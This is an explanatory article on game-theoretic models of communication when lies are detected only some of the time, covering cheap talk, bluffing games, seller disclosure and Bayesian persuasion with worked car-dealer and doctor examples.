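# Communication when lies are detected only some of the time

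## Lies, senders, receivers and a detector that sometimes works

Lie detection in strategic communication is the study of what people say, and what others can believe, when false statements are detected only some of the time. The subject belongs mainly to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. It applies wherever someone has to act on another person's word. Tax offices audit a fraction of returns, fact-checkers check a few of a politician's claims, and cross-examination exposes only some false witnesses. More recently, researchers have built lie detectors for language models, and these also miss some lies.

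A used-car dealer knows whether a car is sound, and the buyer doesn't. When the buyer asks, the dealer says "it's a good car". The buyer may have brought a mechanic, who may or may not find the rust. In the standard vocabulary, the dealer is the *sender*, the buyer is the *receiver*, and the dealer's claim is the *message*. The *state* is the fact the dealer knows and the buyer wants to know, which here is whether the car is good or bad.

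### Lying and deceiving

A message can be a lie only if its words have a meaning that both parties accept. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) treats each message as a claim that the true state is in a certain set. The message is a lie if the sender knows that the state is outside that set. "This car is good or average" is true of a good car, though it is not the whole truth.

This definition doesn't refer to motives, though some philosophers hold that a liar must also intend to deceive. Sobel leaves intention out and cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

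Sobel calls a message deceptive if the sender had another one available that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Under this definition, lying and deception can each occur without the other. If every dealer calls every car immaculate and every buyer discounts the word accordingly, the dealers lie but deceive nobody, which is usually called puffery. A dealer who truthfully mentions that the car passed its last inspection, but leaves out a crash since then, can deceive without lying. A lie detector would not flag the second dealer, because it compares words with the facts and not with what the buyer concludes from them.

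### From cheap talk to disclosure

Game theorists predict what the dealer will say by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies and accompanying beliefs from which neither party would gain by changing strategy alone. The receiver's beliefs must follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. So in equilibrium a buyer knows how often dealers lie, but can still be wrong about a particular car.

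Without a detector, the dealer's statement is *cheap talk*, which means that it costs nothing to make, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the sender says the same thing in every state and the receiver ignores it. Under *verifiable disclosure*, the opposite extreme, the sender may withhold information but cannot make a false claim. At least in the textbook case, even a sharp conflict of interest then does the receiver no harm, because a dealer with a good car will say so, and so the buyer reads silence as bad news.

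Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes cheap talk and disclosure as two extremes of a continuum and models the cases between them with a cost of lying. That cost can come from a random check with a penalty attached, the work of falsifying records, or people's dislike of telling lies. The continuum can also be ordered by the probability of detection, with cheap talk at zero and disclosure at one, although certain detection matches disclosure only loosely. If the dealer can say only "good" or "bad", a detector that catches every lie reveals the state, so the dealer can withhold information only if vague statements or silence are also allowed. The amount of information conveyed also need not rise evenly with the probability of detection. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that when the two parties' interests partly agree, an equilibrium in which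 the receiver learns everything can exist even if the detector misses more than half of all lies.

The models also differ in when the sender decides what to say. An ordinary dealer decides car by car, but a sender with *commitment* is bound in advance to a rule for what to say in each state, and the receiver knows the rule. An example is a dealership chain with a published grading policy that its salespeople cannot override. The policy may grade some bad cars "good" at a known rate, which these models count as lying. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find that a sender with commitment lies more as detection improves.

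### What the detector's silence is worth

A detector's *detection rate*, *q*, is the probability that it flags a lie, and its *false-alarm rate*, *r*, is the probability that it flags a true statement. Machine-learning researchers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If *q* and *r* are equal, the detector is useless because it is as likely to flag a true statement as a lie. The simplest models set *r* to zero, so a flag proves that the statement is a lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) uses a more general detector, which emits a 0 or a 1 with a probability that depends on both the state and the message.

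For example, say one car in three is good, and the dealer says "good" every time. The buyer will buy only if at least 50% sure that the car is good. The detector catches half of all lies and raises no false alarms. Min and Ederer draw their graphs for the same prior and threshold.

Take 300 cars. A hundred are good, and the detector stays silent on all of them. Two hundred are bad, and it flags a hundred. That leaves 200 unflagged statements, of which 100 are true. As a formula, the probability that an unflagged "good" is true is

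(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Without the detector, the buyer would have put the chance at one in three and walked away. With it, the buyer is just confident enough to buy any unflagged car. The detector makes the statements it doesn't flag more credible, including the hundred lies it missed. For any other detection rate *q*, the last 1/2 in the denominator becomes 1 − *q*, so the buyer's confidence is 40% when *q* is 25%, and 67% when *q* is 75% (the reference's own calculation, like the other worked figures below).

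The dealer benefits from the detector. Sales rise from none to 200, and half of the cars sold are bad. In Sobel's terms, the detector also, oddly, makes deception possible. When buyers ignored what dealers said, calling a bad car "good" was a lie, but it deceived nobody. With the detector, the same lie, if undetected, raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the car is good from one-third to one-half, which is further from the truth. The buyer has made no error of reasoning and knows that half of these purchases will be bad.

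The detector also gives words a fixed meaning. In pure cheap talk, dealers could all use "bad" to mean good, and buyers would adapt. Min and Ederer point out that this freedom disappears once someone checks statements against their literal meaning, because an unflagged message is then somewhat credible as a claim about the state it names.

All this depends on what kind of thing the detector detects. A *truth detector* sometimes confirms that a true statement is true, and never says anything about a false one. A *state detector* sometimes reveals the state itself, whatever the sender said. A mechanic who hunts for faults works as a lie detector as long as the dealer keeps saying "good", since finding a fault and catching a lie are then the same event. A mechanic who either gives a full verdict on the car or doesn't turn up is a state detector. Here is the running example with each kind, working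 half the time:

| Detector | Buyer learns that the car is good | Buyer learns that the car is bad | Chance of a good car if the detector is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | never | 1 time in 3 | 1/2 |
| Truth detector | 1 time in 6 | never | 1/5 |
| State detector | 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 3 | 1/3 |

A buyer has more reason to believe a message when a lie detector stays silent, and less reason when a truth detector does. Silence from a state detector gives the buyer no information, so the buyer's estimate is back at one in three.

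People do draw inferences of this kind, though more weakly than the numbers would justify. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) first modeled a Bayesian reader who doesn't know which headlines have been fact-checked. Warnings on some headlines raise this reader's belief in the others, whatever the starting belief. The researchers then showed 12 true and 12 false headlines to 5,271 Americans, about half of whom saw a "disputed" tag on six of the false ones. Of the 18 untagged headlines, 12 were true, so a reader who knew the numbers could have gone from 50% to 67% belief in an untagged headline. Average accuracy ratings for untagged headlines rose by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that many participants never noticed the tags or didn't know how to interpret them.

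In their second experiment, the researchers made the warning hard to miss by stamping "FALSE" in red across the picture, and participants knew that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines. People said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines were stamped, and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones when other false headlines were stamped. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. That fits the bottom row of the table. Marking both truths and lies makes the fact-checkers close to a state detector, so a missing stamp no longer counts in a headline's favour.

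Readers may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is true, even if nobody checked it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people about news posts, some of which carried labels on AI-generated images. The labels disclosed how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it was true. Yet participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims paired with labelled AI images.

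### When the risk of getting caught keeps people honest

So far the dealer has lied every time, and getting caught has cost nothing but the sale. Suppose instead that an uncaught lie gains the sender *g* and a caught one costs *P*, both measured against telling the truth. A lie is then worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qP* on average. Honesty pays when that is zero or less, which rearranges to

*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *P*).

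With *g* = 1 and *P* = 9 the right-hand side is 10%. A detector that misses nine lies in ten is enough.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, Eide (1997) describes a version in which the offender compares not offending with a gamble that leaves them richer by the gain if they aren't caught and poorer by the fine if they are. The condition above is the special case in which the person cares only about the average outcome. A sender who dislikes risk will become honest at a lower detection rate.

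In theory *q* and *P* are interchangeable, so a penalty of 99 would bring the required detection rate down to 1%. In practice, so low a rate would probably not be enough. Most of the empirical studies in Eide's survey find that a higher probability of punishment deters crime, and that severity does so to a lesser degree. Deterrence also depends on the probability the offender perceives, so a detector that the dealer has never heard of has no deterrent effect, however good it is, although it can still inform the buyer.

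A detector can therefore help a receiver in two ways. The *information effect* is the gain from what the receiver learns from a flag or its absence. The *deterrence effect* is the gain from lies that senders don't tell because they might get caught. Some models contain only one of these effects. In Kartik's model, lying directly reduces the sender's utility and the receiver sees only the message, so the only effect is deterrence. In Min and Ederer's model, being caught does not in itself harm the sender, so detection matters only through what the receiver learns. This is the case *P* = 0 in the condition above, which then requires *q* = 1.

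The 300 cars show how far apart the two effects can be. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one, which gives a 50% threshold. If there is no penalty and the dealers always say "good", a 10% detection rate is worth nothing, because an unflagged car is still only 36% likely to be good and the buyer stays away. At 50% the buyer buys the unflagged cars but breaks even, gaining 100 on the good ones and losing 100 on the bad ones. The information has value only above that rate, and at 75% it is worth 50. With a penalty of 9, even the 10% detector makes telling the truth at least as good for dealers as lying. If they tell the truth, the buyer takes the hundred good cars and gains the full 100. An official who judged the 10% detector by its flags would rate it higher without the penalty, when it flags about 20 lies but helps nobody, than with the penalty, when there are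 no lies to flag.

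## Senders who choose each message freely: from no information to full disclosure

In the three models below, there is no fine for lying, and the sender observes the state before choosing a message. Getting caught matters only because it changes what the receiver believes. That change hurts some senders badly and others not at all, so the same detector can increase lying, reduce it or eliminate it.

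### Pure conflict: the bluffing game

Two people play for money with a pack of cards. The sender looks at a card, which is equally likely to be red or black, and names a colour. The receiver then guesses whether the statement is true and wins the round if the guess is correct. Otherwise, the sender wins. Holm (2004), in *Detection Biases in Bluffing*, calls this the bluffing game. One player's gain is always the other's loss, unlike on the car lot, where the sale of a good car can please both the dealer and the buyer.

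Without a detector, the statement carries no information in equilibrium, and each player wins half the rounds. Half of all statements are false, even if the sender always says "black", because half the cards are red.

Holm then gives the receiver a signal, such as a blush or a tic, that sometimes betrays the sender. In the lie-detection version, the signal appears with probability *q* if the statement is false and never if it is true. Suppose *q* is 50% and the sender still lies half the time. In 300 rounds there are 150 truths and 150 lies, 75 of which the signal exposes. The unflagged statements are then 150 truths and 75 lies, so the receiver should believe all of them. But if the receiver does so, the sender loses every round by telling the truth and wins half the rounds by lying, and therefore does better by lying more.

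This stops when unflagged statements are no longer worth believing. Write λ for the share of statements that are lies. A share 1 − λ of all statements is true, and a share λ(1 − *q*) consists of lies that the detector missed. The receiver has no reason to prefer either guess about an unflagged statement when the two shares are equal:

1 − λ = λ(1 − *q*), which gives λ = 1/(2 − *q*).

The receiver also has to keep the sender from drifting to all truths or all lies. If the receiver believes an unflagged statement with probability β, the sender wins with a truth 1 − β of the time and with a lie (1 − *q*)β of the time. These are equal when β = 1/(2 − *q*), and the sender's chance of winning is then

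1 − β = (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*).

With no detection, the sender lies in half the rounds and wins half. At *q* = 50% the sender lies in two-thirds of rounds and wins a third, and at *q* = 90% the sender lies 91% of the time and wins 9%. As detection improves, the sender lies more often, but the receiver does better. In 300 rounds at 50% there are 100 truths, 100 exposed lies and 100 missed lies. These are the same counts as on the car lot, but here they result from the sender's choices rather than the share of bad cars.

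The extra lies limit the sender's losses. If the sender still lied only half the time at *q* = 50%, the receiver would win 225 rounds out of 300 instead of 200. As Holm puts it, the sender is squeezed between lying at the risk of exposure and telling the truth to someone who is inclined to believe it. The same happens with Min and Ederer's committed sender.

How often people lie is a poor measure of how much a detector helps, because the frequency of lies depends on whether the signal exposes lies or truths more often. If the signal exposes only truths, Holm's result reverses and the sender tells the truth more often as the signal improves, while the receiver gains as much as before. If the signal exposes truths and lies equally often, there is an equilibrium in which the sender still lies half the time. Yet when the signal exposes half of each, the sender wins only a quarter of the rounds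 (this report's calculation from Holm's general formula).

A review by Vrij of some 40 studies, which Holm cites, found that people correctly judged 67% of true statements but only 44% of lies. This gap could not last in Holm's bluffing game. A sender facing such a receiver would win 56% of the time by lying and 33% by telling the truth, so the sender would always lie and the receiver would stop believing anything. In equilibrium the receiver is equally accurate about truths and lies, judging each correctly two-thirds of the time when *q* is 50%. This is consistent with the studies because experimenters usually told the senders whether to lie.

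With a detector and equal odds on the two colours, the equilibrium is unique. Holm (2010), in *Truth and lie detection in bluffing*, reports that the results also hold when odds and payoffs are unequal, and that the equilibrium is then unique if the signals are likely enough to appear.

### A detector that does not exist

The sender's behaviour depends on what the sender believes about the detector. Holm imagines an army that captures an enemy officer who knows whether the coming attack will target Redding or Blackburn. The interrogators falsely convince the officer that they have a machine that catches most lies and that they trust it. If the officer plays the equilibrium strategy, the answer will probably be a lie, so the army should defend Blackburn if the officer says "Redding".

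The formula puts a value on the trick. If the officer believes in a detection rate of 90%, the interrogators are right 91% of the time simply by disbelieving the answer. A working machine would have given them the same 91%, because in equilibrium the receiver gains nothing by believing unflagged statements instead of rejecting them. The machine earns its keep through what the officer expects of it, and its actual readings add nothing. (With no machine at all and an officer who knew it, they would be right half the time.)

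Holm cautions that an officer who sees through the trick can pretend to be fooled and tell the truth, expecting the interrogators to take it for a lie. The interrogators might anticipate that too, and this reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

### What people did with real cards

Holm (2004), in *Biases in Bluffing*, also ran the game with 42 economics students at Lund University. They sat face to face and kept the role of sender or receiver for ten rounds, with a new opponent in each of the first seven. The winner of each round earned 15 Swedish kronor, about two dollars at the time. Receivers had no machine to detect lies, so they had to rely on looking and listening.

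The senders told the truth in 137 of 210 statements, or 65%. The equilibrium without lie detection predicts 50%, and the equilibrium with it predicts less than that. The receivers didn't take advantage of this honesty. They guessed "true" only 46% of the time and won 47.6% of the rounds, but would have won 65% by believing every statement.

A dislike of lying would explain the senders' surplus of truths more simply than a signal that exposes truths more often than lies. Such a signal would fit the surplus, but the receivers should then have won more than half the rounds, and they did not. A dislike of lying still leaves open why the receivers were so suspicious. Holm also points out that the senders had little reason to show strain, because the players were strangers, a lie about a card causes little guilt, and saying "red" takes no more thought when it is false.

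Senders seemed to know something about their own bluffing ability. Before the game, players rated three statements about their abilities. Senders who said they were good at bluffing tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.40), and those who thought others could tell when they were lying tended to earn less (−0.43). With only 21 senders, both correlations are uncertain. Receivers' ratings of their own skill at spotting lies had almost no relation to their earnings (0.10).

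In two of the three sessions, Holm then measured how much the receivers valued lie detection. The sender now named a colour without looking at the card, unless the receiver paid for the sender to look first. A receiver who can spot lies should want the sender to look, since a sender who doesn't know the colour can't reveal it. By the formula above, this would be worth up to 2.5 kronor a round with *q* at 50%. Most of the 14 receivers bid nothing, and average bids ranged from 0.7 to 2 kronor.

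In *Face-to-Face Lying*, Holm and Kawagoe (2008) ran similar experiments in Sweden and Japan and again found more truth-telling than the equilibrium predicts. Many participants said they were good at detecting lies, but few acted on that belief when money was at stake. So these experiments are evidence about how people bluff when nobody has a reliable detector, but they don't test the prediction that a better detector produces more lies.

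### When every seller wants to look good

The belief that the card player wants the receiver to hold depends on the card. If the card is red, the player wants the receiver to think it is black, and if it is black, to think it is red. Sellers are different because they all want buyers to think highly of what they sell.

Suppose each car has a quality score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally common. The dealer states a score, and the buyer pays a price equal to the score they expect. The dealer wants the highest price whatever the car's quality. The detector flags a false score with probability *q* and never flags a true one.

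Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe a model of this kind by Dziuda and Salas (2018). Its equilibrium has two cutoffs; call the lower one *a* and the upper one *h*. Dealers whose cars score below *a* lie and claim a score above *h*. All other dealers tell the truth. In Sadakane and Tam's own model, by contrast, the receiver decides when to pay for a check. The prices and formulas that follow are this reference's own calculations for evenly spread scores.

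A flagged dealer must have a car that scores below *a*, since nobody else lies, and so is paid the average of those scores, *a*/2. A dealer who claims a score between *a* and *h* is paid that score, because no liar makes such a claim. Every unflagged claim above *h* fetches *h*. These claims must all fetch the same price, because liars would switch to any that fetched more. The price can't be lower than *h*, or liars would claim a score just under *h*, which buyers believe. It can't be higher either, because a claim of exactly *h* comes from cars that score *h* or less.

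When *q* is 50%, the cutoffs are 0.4 and 0.6. Consider a dealer whose car scores 0.5. Telling the truth gets the dealer 0.5. Claiming 0.9 gets 0.6 if the detector misses the lie but only 0.2 if it flags it, for an average of 0.4. This dealer tells the truth, because a flag would lump the car in with the worst on the lot. A dealer whose car scores 0.3 would also average 0.4 by claiming 0.9, and so lies, because the truth would bring only 0.3.

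This is the honesty condition of the previous section, *q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *P*), except that the penalty now comes from the buyers. For the 0.5 car, the gain *g* from a missed lie is 0.1 and the loss *P* from a flag is 0.3, so a detection rate of 25% would keep this dealer honest at those prices. For a car at 0.4, both are 0.2, and the required rate is exactly 50%. A dealer with a 0.1 car gains from lying at any detection rate, because even a flagged lie brings 0.2, twice the car's value.

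### From *q* = 0 to *q* = 1

Two conditions determine the cutoffs. The dealer at *a* must be indifferent between the truth and the gamble:

*a* = (1 − *q*)*h* + *q* × *a*/2, or equally (1 − *q*)(*h* − *a*/2) = *a*/2.

Buyers must also be right, on average, to pay *h* for an unflagged high claim. Honest dealers above *h* make up a share 1 − *h* of all dealers, and their cars exceed *h* by (1 − *h*)/2 on average. Liars whom the detector misses make up a share (1 − *q*)*a*, and their cars fall short of *h* by *h* − *a*/2 on average. The excess and the shortfall must cancel:

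(1 − *h*)²/2 = (1 − *q*)*a*(*h* − *a*/2).

By the first condition, the right-hand side equals *a*²/2. So 1 − *h* = *a*, which means that liars are exactly as numerous as the honest dealers they imitate. Putting *h* = 1 − *a* back into the first condition gives

*a* = 2(1 − *q*)/(4 − 3*q*).

The result has the structure that Sadakane and Tam describe, with *a* below *h* at every detection rate between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows the buyer's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the price and the true score.

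| Detection rate *q* | Dealers below this score lie | They claim more than | Share of cars whose score the buyer learns exactly | Buyer's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.083 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8% | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.059 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.026 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 69% | 0.011 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | all | 0 |

At *q* = 0 every car sells for 0.5 and the buyer learns nothing, while at *q* = 1 the buyer learns everything. The larger gains come at higher detection rates. Raising the rate from zero to 25% removes about a ninth of the original error, while raising it from 50% to 80% removes more than a third.

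As the detection rate *q* rises, dealers lie steadily less, whereas the card player in the bluffing game lies more. At *q* = 80%, only 25% of dealers lie, while the card player lies in 83% of rounds. The card player loses the round by telling the truth to someone who believes it, and loses no more than that by being caught in a lie. A dealer with a middling car can get a middling price by telling the truth, but loses that price if a lie is flagged.

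Larger claims also come from more liars per honest dealer, so they earn no more than modest ones. At *q* = 50%, there is one liar for every honest dealer at a claim of 0.8, and two at a claim of 1. The detector flags half the liars, which leaves one undetected liar per honest dealer at a claim of 1. The average of a perfect car and a typical liar's car is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

The honest dealers with the best cars pay for this. One with a 0.95 car still gets only 0.6, though that is more than the 0.5 it would fetch without a detector. The average price stays at 0.5 whatever the detection rate, so dealers as a group neither gain nor lose, but the detector moves money from dealers with cars worth less than 0.5 to dealers with cars worth more.

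A state detector with the same rate would do better here. If it worked half the time, the buyer would pay 0.5 the rest of the time, and the mean squared error would be 0.042 instead of 0.059. No dealer would have a reason to be honest, but the buyer would learn enough directly to make up for that. This comparison assumes that both detectors are free and their rates are fixed.

### What buyers believe about unexpected claims

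Unless the model restricts what buyers may believe, it has other equilibria besides the cutoff equilibrium. Suppose every dealer claims a perfect score of 1. Almost every claim is then a lie, so whether the detector flags it depends on chance, and buyers pay 0.5 either way. Suppose also that buyers take any other claim to mean the car is worthless. Then no dealer has a reason to claim anything else, and the detector is useless at any detection rate below 100%.

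Bayes' rule allows those beliefs because it doesn't restrict what a buyer believes after a claim that no dealer makes in equilibrium. Sadakane and Tam report that Dziuda and Salas obtain a unique equilibrium under certain refinement criteria, which are extra conditions, commonly on beliefs about such unexpected messages. One condition that would rule out the equilibrium just described is that buyers believe an unexpected claim if the detector doesn't flag it. A dealer with a 0.9 car would then say so and receive 0.9. The cutoff equilibrium survives this condition. Its unexpected claims are those below *a*, and at *q* = 50% a dealer with a 0.3 car gains nothing from a buyer who believes "0.3".

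That seems reasonable to expect of buyers, since an honest "0.9" is true and the detector has not contradicted it. But the result depends on some such assumption. If buyers have stopped paying attention to messages, a better detector alone might not get them to start again.

### Partly shared interests

A doctor knows how serious a patient's condition is and wants the patient to rest a little more than the patient would choose if fully informed. Neither wants far too much rest or far too little. Balbuzanov shows that with interests like these, full disclosure can be possible even when a detector misses most lies. But if the doctor must name one exact level of severity, full disclosure is possible only when every lie is detected (*q* = 1) or when the detection rate falls in an intermediate band. A detector that catches nearly every lie can therefore leave the receiver worse off than one that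 catches half of them, even in the receiver's best equilibrium.

The standard textbook model of partly aligned interests shows where the band comes from (again the reference's own calculation). The state lies between 0 and 1. The patient's favourite action equals the state, and the doctor's is higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and their own favourite. A doctor who is honest and believed therefore loses *b*².

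Now suppose all doctors are honest and the patient believes every unflagged statement. A doctor who falsely claims the state is *m* is buying a gamble. With probability 1 − *q* the patient does *m*. With probability *q* the detector flags the claim, and the patient does something else, *y*. The liar's expected loss has two parts:

(favourite action − average action)² + *q*(1 − *q*)(*y* − *m*)².

The second part is the variance of the gamble. The first part is zero for a doctor whose favourite action equals the average, so the variance alone must be at least *b*² to deter that doctor. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is zero when *q* is 0 or 100% and largest when *q* is 50%. A detector of middling quality therefore makes the outcome of a lie as unpredictable as possible, which deters a sender who dislikes extreme outcomes.

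The patient can add to the variance by reacting to a flag with an action far from the claim, at 0 or 1. When *q* is 50% or less, the hardest claim to police is *m* = 1/2, where the patient can move at most 1/2 away. Full disclosure then requires

*q*(1 − *q*) ≥ 4*b*².

When *q* is between 50% and 100%, a reaction of 0 deters false claims of 2*b* or more, because even a doctor in state 0 would find such a claim too high. Lower claims need a reaction of 1, and the claims just under 2*b* are the hardest, which gives

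*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*b*)² ≥ *b*².

With a bias of 0.1, full disclosure is possible at detection rates from about 4% to 98%. With a bias of 0.2, the range is 20% to 87%. At a bias of 0.25, it shrinks to a single point, 50%, and for larger biases full disclosure requires perfect detection. Without a detector, a doctor with a bias of 0.2 can credibly convey at most whether the state is above or below 0.1. The patient's mean squared error is then 0.061, compared with 0.083 with no information. A detector that catches 20% of lies can reduce this error to zero.

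A 95% detector fails with the same bias of 0.2 because no reaction to a flagged claim of "0.2" deters every doctor from making that claim falsely. A doctor in state 0 wants the patient to believe it. If the patient reacts to a flag with 0, this doctor risks nothing by lying, since a flagged lie gives a loss of 0.04, the same as honesty, and a missed one gives no loss. So the patient would have to react with a high action, say 1. But then a doctor in state 0.8, whose favourite action is 1, will say "0.2" in order to get caught. The lie produces the favourite action 95% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.032, less than the 0.04 from honesty. Any milder reaction that is high enough to deter the doctor in state 0 tempts some other doctor in the same way. With a 50% detector, trying to get caught is far too risky, because the patient would believe "0.2" half the time.

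Balbuzanov finds that allowing vague messages makes full disclosure possible at every sufficiently high detection rate. In the example, a doctor in state 0.2 can say "the state is 0.2, or else it is at least 0.6 but not quite 1". The patient takes this to mean 0.2, because doctors in the higher states say something else. The statement is true in state 0.8, so a doctor there can't be flagged for making it and would get an action of 0.2. A doctor in state 0 who makes it is lying, and the patient can respond to a flag with an action of 1. If doctors in states below 0.4 use vague messages like this one and the others name their state precisely, full disclosure is also possible with the 95% detector. Precise messages suffice at lower rates, so full disclosure is possible at every rate from 20% to 100%.

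Full disclosure relies on reactions that the patient never has to carry out. No doctor lies in a fully disclosing equilibrium, so no flag appears and the patient never gets to test the belief that a flagged "0.2" means 1. In the market for cars, by contrast, buyers regularly see flagged dealers and can learn what those dealers' cars are worth. Full disclosure is also only one of several possible outcomes, because the equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender exists here too.

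## Senders bound to a policy: when better detection does not help the receiver

The dealers and doctors above could say whatever they liked, and their models also had equilibria in which the receiver ignores the sender. Commitment removes these equilibria, because the sender's rule fixes how strong each message is as evidence, and a receiver who knows the rule has no reason to ignore that evidence.

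*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a sender can gain this way. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction every time, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Thirty of every hundred defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. An investigation that reveals nothing leads to no convictions, and one that reveals everything leads to 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. If it incriminated any more innocent people, the judge would stop convicting.

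The same arithmetic works for a dealership chain with a published grading policy. One car in three is good, and buyers want to be at least 50% sure that a car is good before they buy it. Out of 300 cars, the chain should call all 100 good ones and 100 of the 200 bad ones "good", which lets it sell 200 cars. A dealer without a policy sells none to the same buyers when there is no detector.

### Adding a detector

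Min and Ederer give the buyer a lie detector that raises no false alarms. The chain knows the detection rate when it chooses its policy. In the table, which uses their formulas, the sender's payoff is the share of cars sold. The receiver's payoff is half the share of cars on which the buyer decides correctly, by buying a good one or refusing a bad one. A buyer who refuses every car is right two-thirds of the time, so their payoff is 0.333.

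| Detection rate *q* | Bad cars called "good" | Good cars called "bad" | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 25% | 67% | none | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 100% | none | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 0.533 | 0.400 |
| 100% | any share | any share | 0.333 | 0.500 |

The top three rows follow from the requirement that at least half of the unflagged "good" cars be good for buyers to accept them. The policy can therefore leave 100 undetected lies alongside the 100 true labels. If the detector catches a quarter of all lies, the chain needs 133 lies for 100 to go undetected. If it catches half, the chain needs 200, which means calling every bad car "good".

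The buyer ends up knowing exactly as much as before, because the chain admits to one fewer bad car for each one the detector exposes. Without a detector, the chain admits that 100 cars are bad. When the detector catches 25% of lies, the chain admits to 67 and the detector exposes 33. At 50%, the chain admits to none and the detector exposes 100. In all three cases the buyer turns down 100 cars, all of them bad, and buys 200, half of them bad.

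This stops when the chain has no honest admissions left to withdraw. Write µ for the prior chance of a good car and *t* for the confidence at which the buyer acts. Min and Ederer show that detection has no effect on either side's payoff until *q* exceeds

1 − µ(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − µ)).

With µ = 1/3 and *t* = 1/2 this is 1/2. For the prosecutor it is 57%.

The threshold is higher when the receiver is harder to persuade. Suppose only one car in ten is good and the buyer insists on 90% confidence. The detector then has to catch 98.8% of lies before it helps the buyer (the reference's own calculation), because this buyer already gets a nearly honest policy without a detector. Out of 1,000 cars, the chain can call only 11 of the 900 bad ones "good" before the buyer walks away. Below the threshold, better detection just lets the chain lie more often. Min and Ederer add that a receiver who had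 to pay for the detector would never buy one that stayed below the threshold.

The result still holds if the rate of false alarms is low enough. It becomes stronger if the sender can give vague answers or if there are more than two states, since detection then doesn't help the receiver no matter how often lies are detected.

### Why the chain calls good cars "bad"

In the fourth row of the table, the chain calls more than half of its good cars "bad", which seems irrational for a business that wants to sell cars.

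Suppose a chain has 900 cars, 300 good and 600 bad. If it called every car "good", a 75% detector would miss 150 of the bad ones, and the chain would sell those along with the 300 good cars. Two-thirds of the 450 cars sold would be good, which is more than the buyer needs. The chain would therefore like to include more bad cars, but it can't because it already calls every bad car "good".

The chain can instead label good cars "bad". If the detector flags a "bad" label, the buyer knows the car is good and takes it. If the detector misses the lie, the car stays among the unflagged "bad" cars, which the buyer will also take if half of them are good. The chain can then sell a few bad cars by honestly labeling them "bad", because the detector doesn't flag true labels.

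Under the best policy, the seller labels 160 good cars "bad". The detector flags 120 of these labels as lies, and those cars sell. Buyers can't distinguish the other 40 from 40 bad cars honestly labeled "bad", and all 80 sell. The seller labels the remaining 140 good cars "good", along with 560 bad ones. The detector misses 140 of the bad ones, so those 140 and the 140 good cars also sell. Total sales are 480, compared with 450 under the simpler policy.

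The chain can't pass off any more bad cars, because each unflagged good car already offsets one bad car. It still sells far fewer than the 600 cars it would sell at any detection rate up to 50%. Above that rate, each improvement in detection reduces the chain's sales and helps the buyer.

Once detection passes the threshold, the rate of lying about bad cars falls from 100% to about 93% and then rises again, while the rate of lying about good cars rises throughout. Across both kinds of car, the share of false labels is one-third with no detector, two-thirds when the detector catches 50% of lies, and four-fifths when it catches 75%.

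### When the policy binds only sometimes

Real policies have exceptions. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, describe a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes whatever message the leader prefers. A firm reads the message and decides how much to invest without knowing which kind it is. Min and Ederer use the same set-up. On the car lot, the published policy determines the labels on some of the cars, and for the rest the salesperson says whatever is most likely to sell the car. The buyer knows what share of the labels follow the policy, but not which ones.

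Suppose the policy binds for one car in three. If buyers trusted unflagged "good" labels, salespeople with a free hand would call all of their bad cars "good", or 133 of the 200 bad cars. Even if the policy were honest, only 100 of the 233 cars labeled "good" (43%) would be good, and the buyer would not buy. A detector that catches 25% of lies removes 33 of them, which leaves 100 good and 100 bad cars, and the buyer is just willing to buy.

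Below a detection rate of 25%, then, nobody buys an unflagged car. A salesperson can sell a good car only by calling it "bad" and hoping that the detector flags the lie. Just under 25%, buyers get nearly 25 good cars this way and no bad ones, and the receiver's payoff is close to 0.375. At 25%, sales jump to 200, but half of those cars are bad, and the receiver's payoff drops to 0.333. It stays there until *q* passes 50% and then rises to 0.5.

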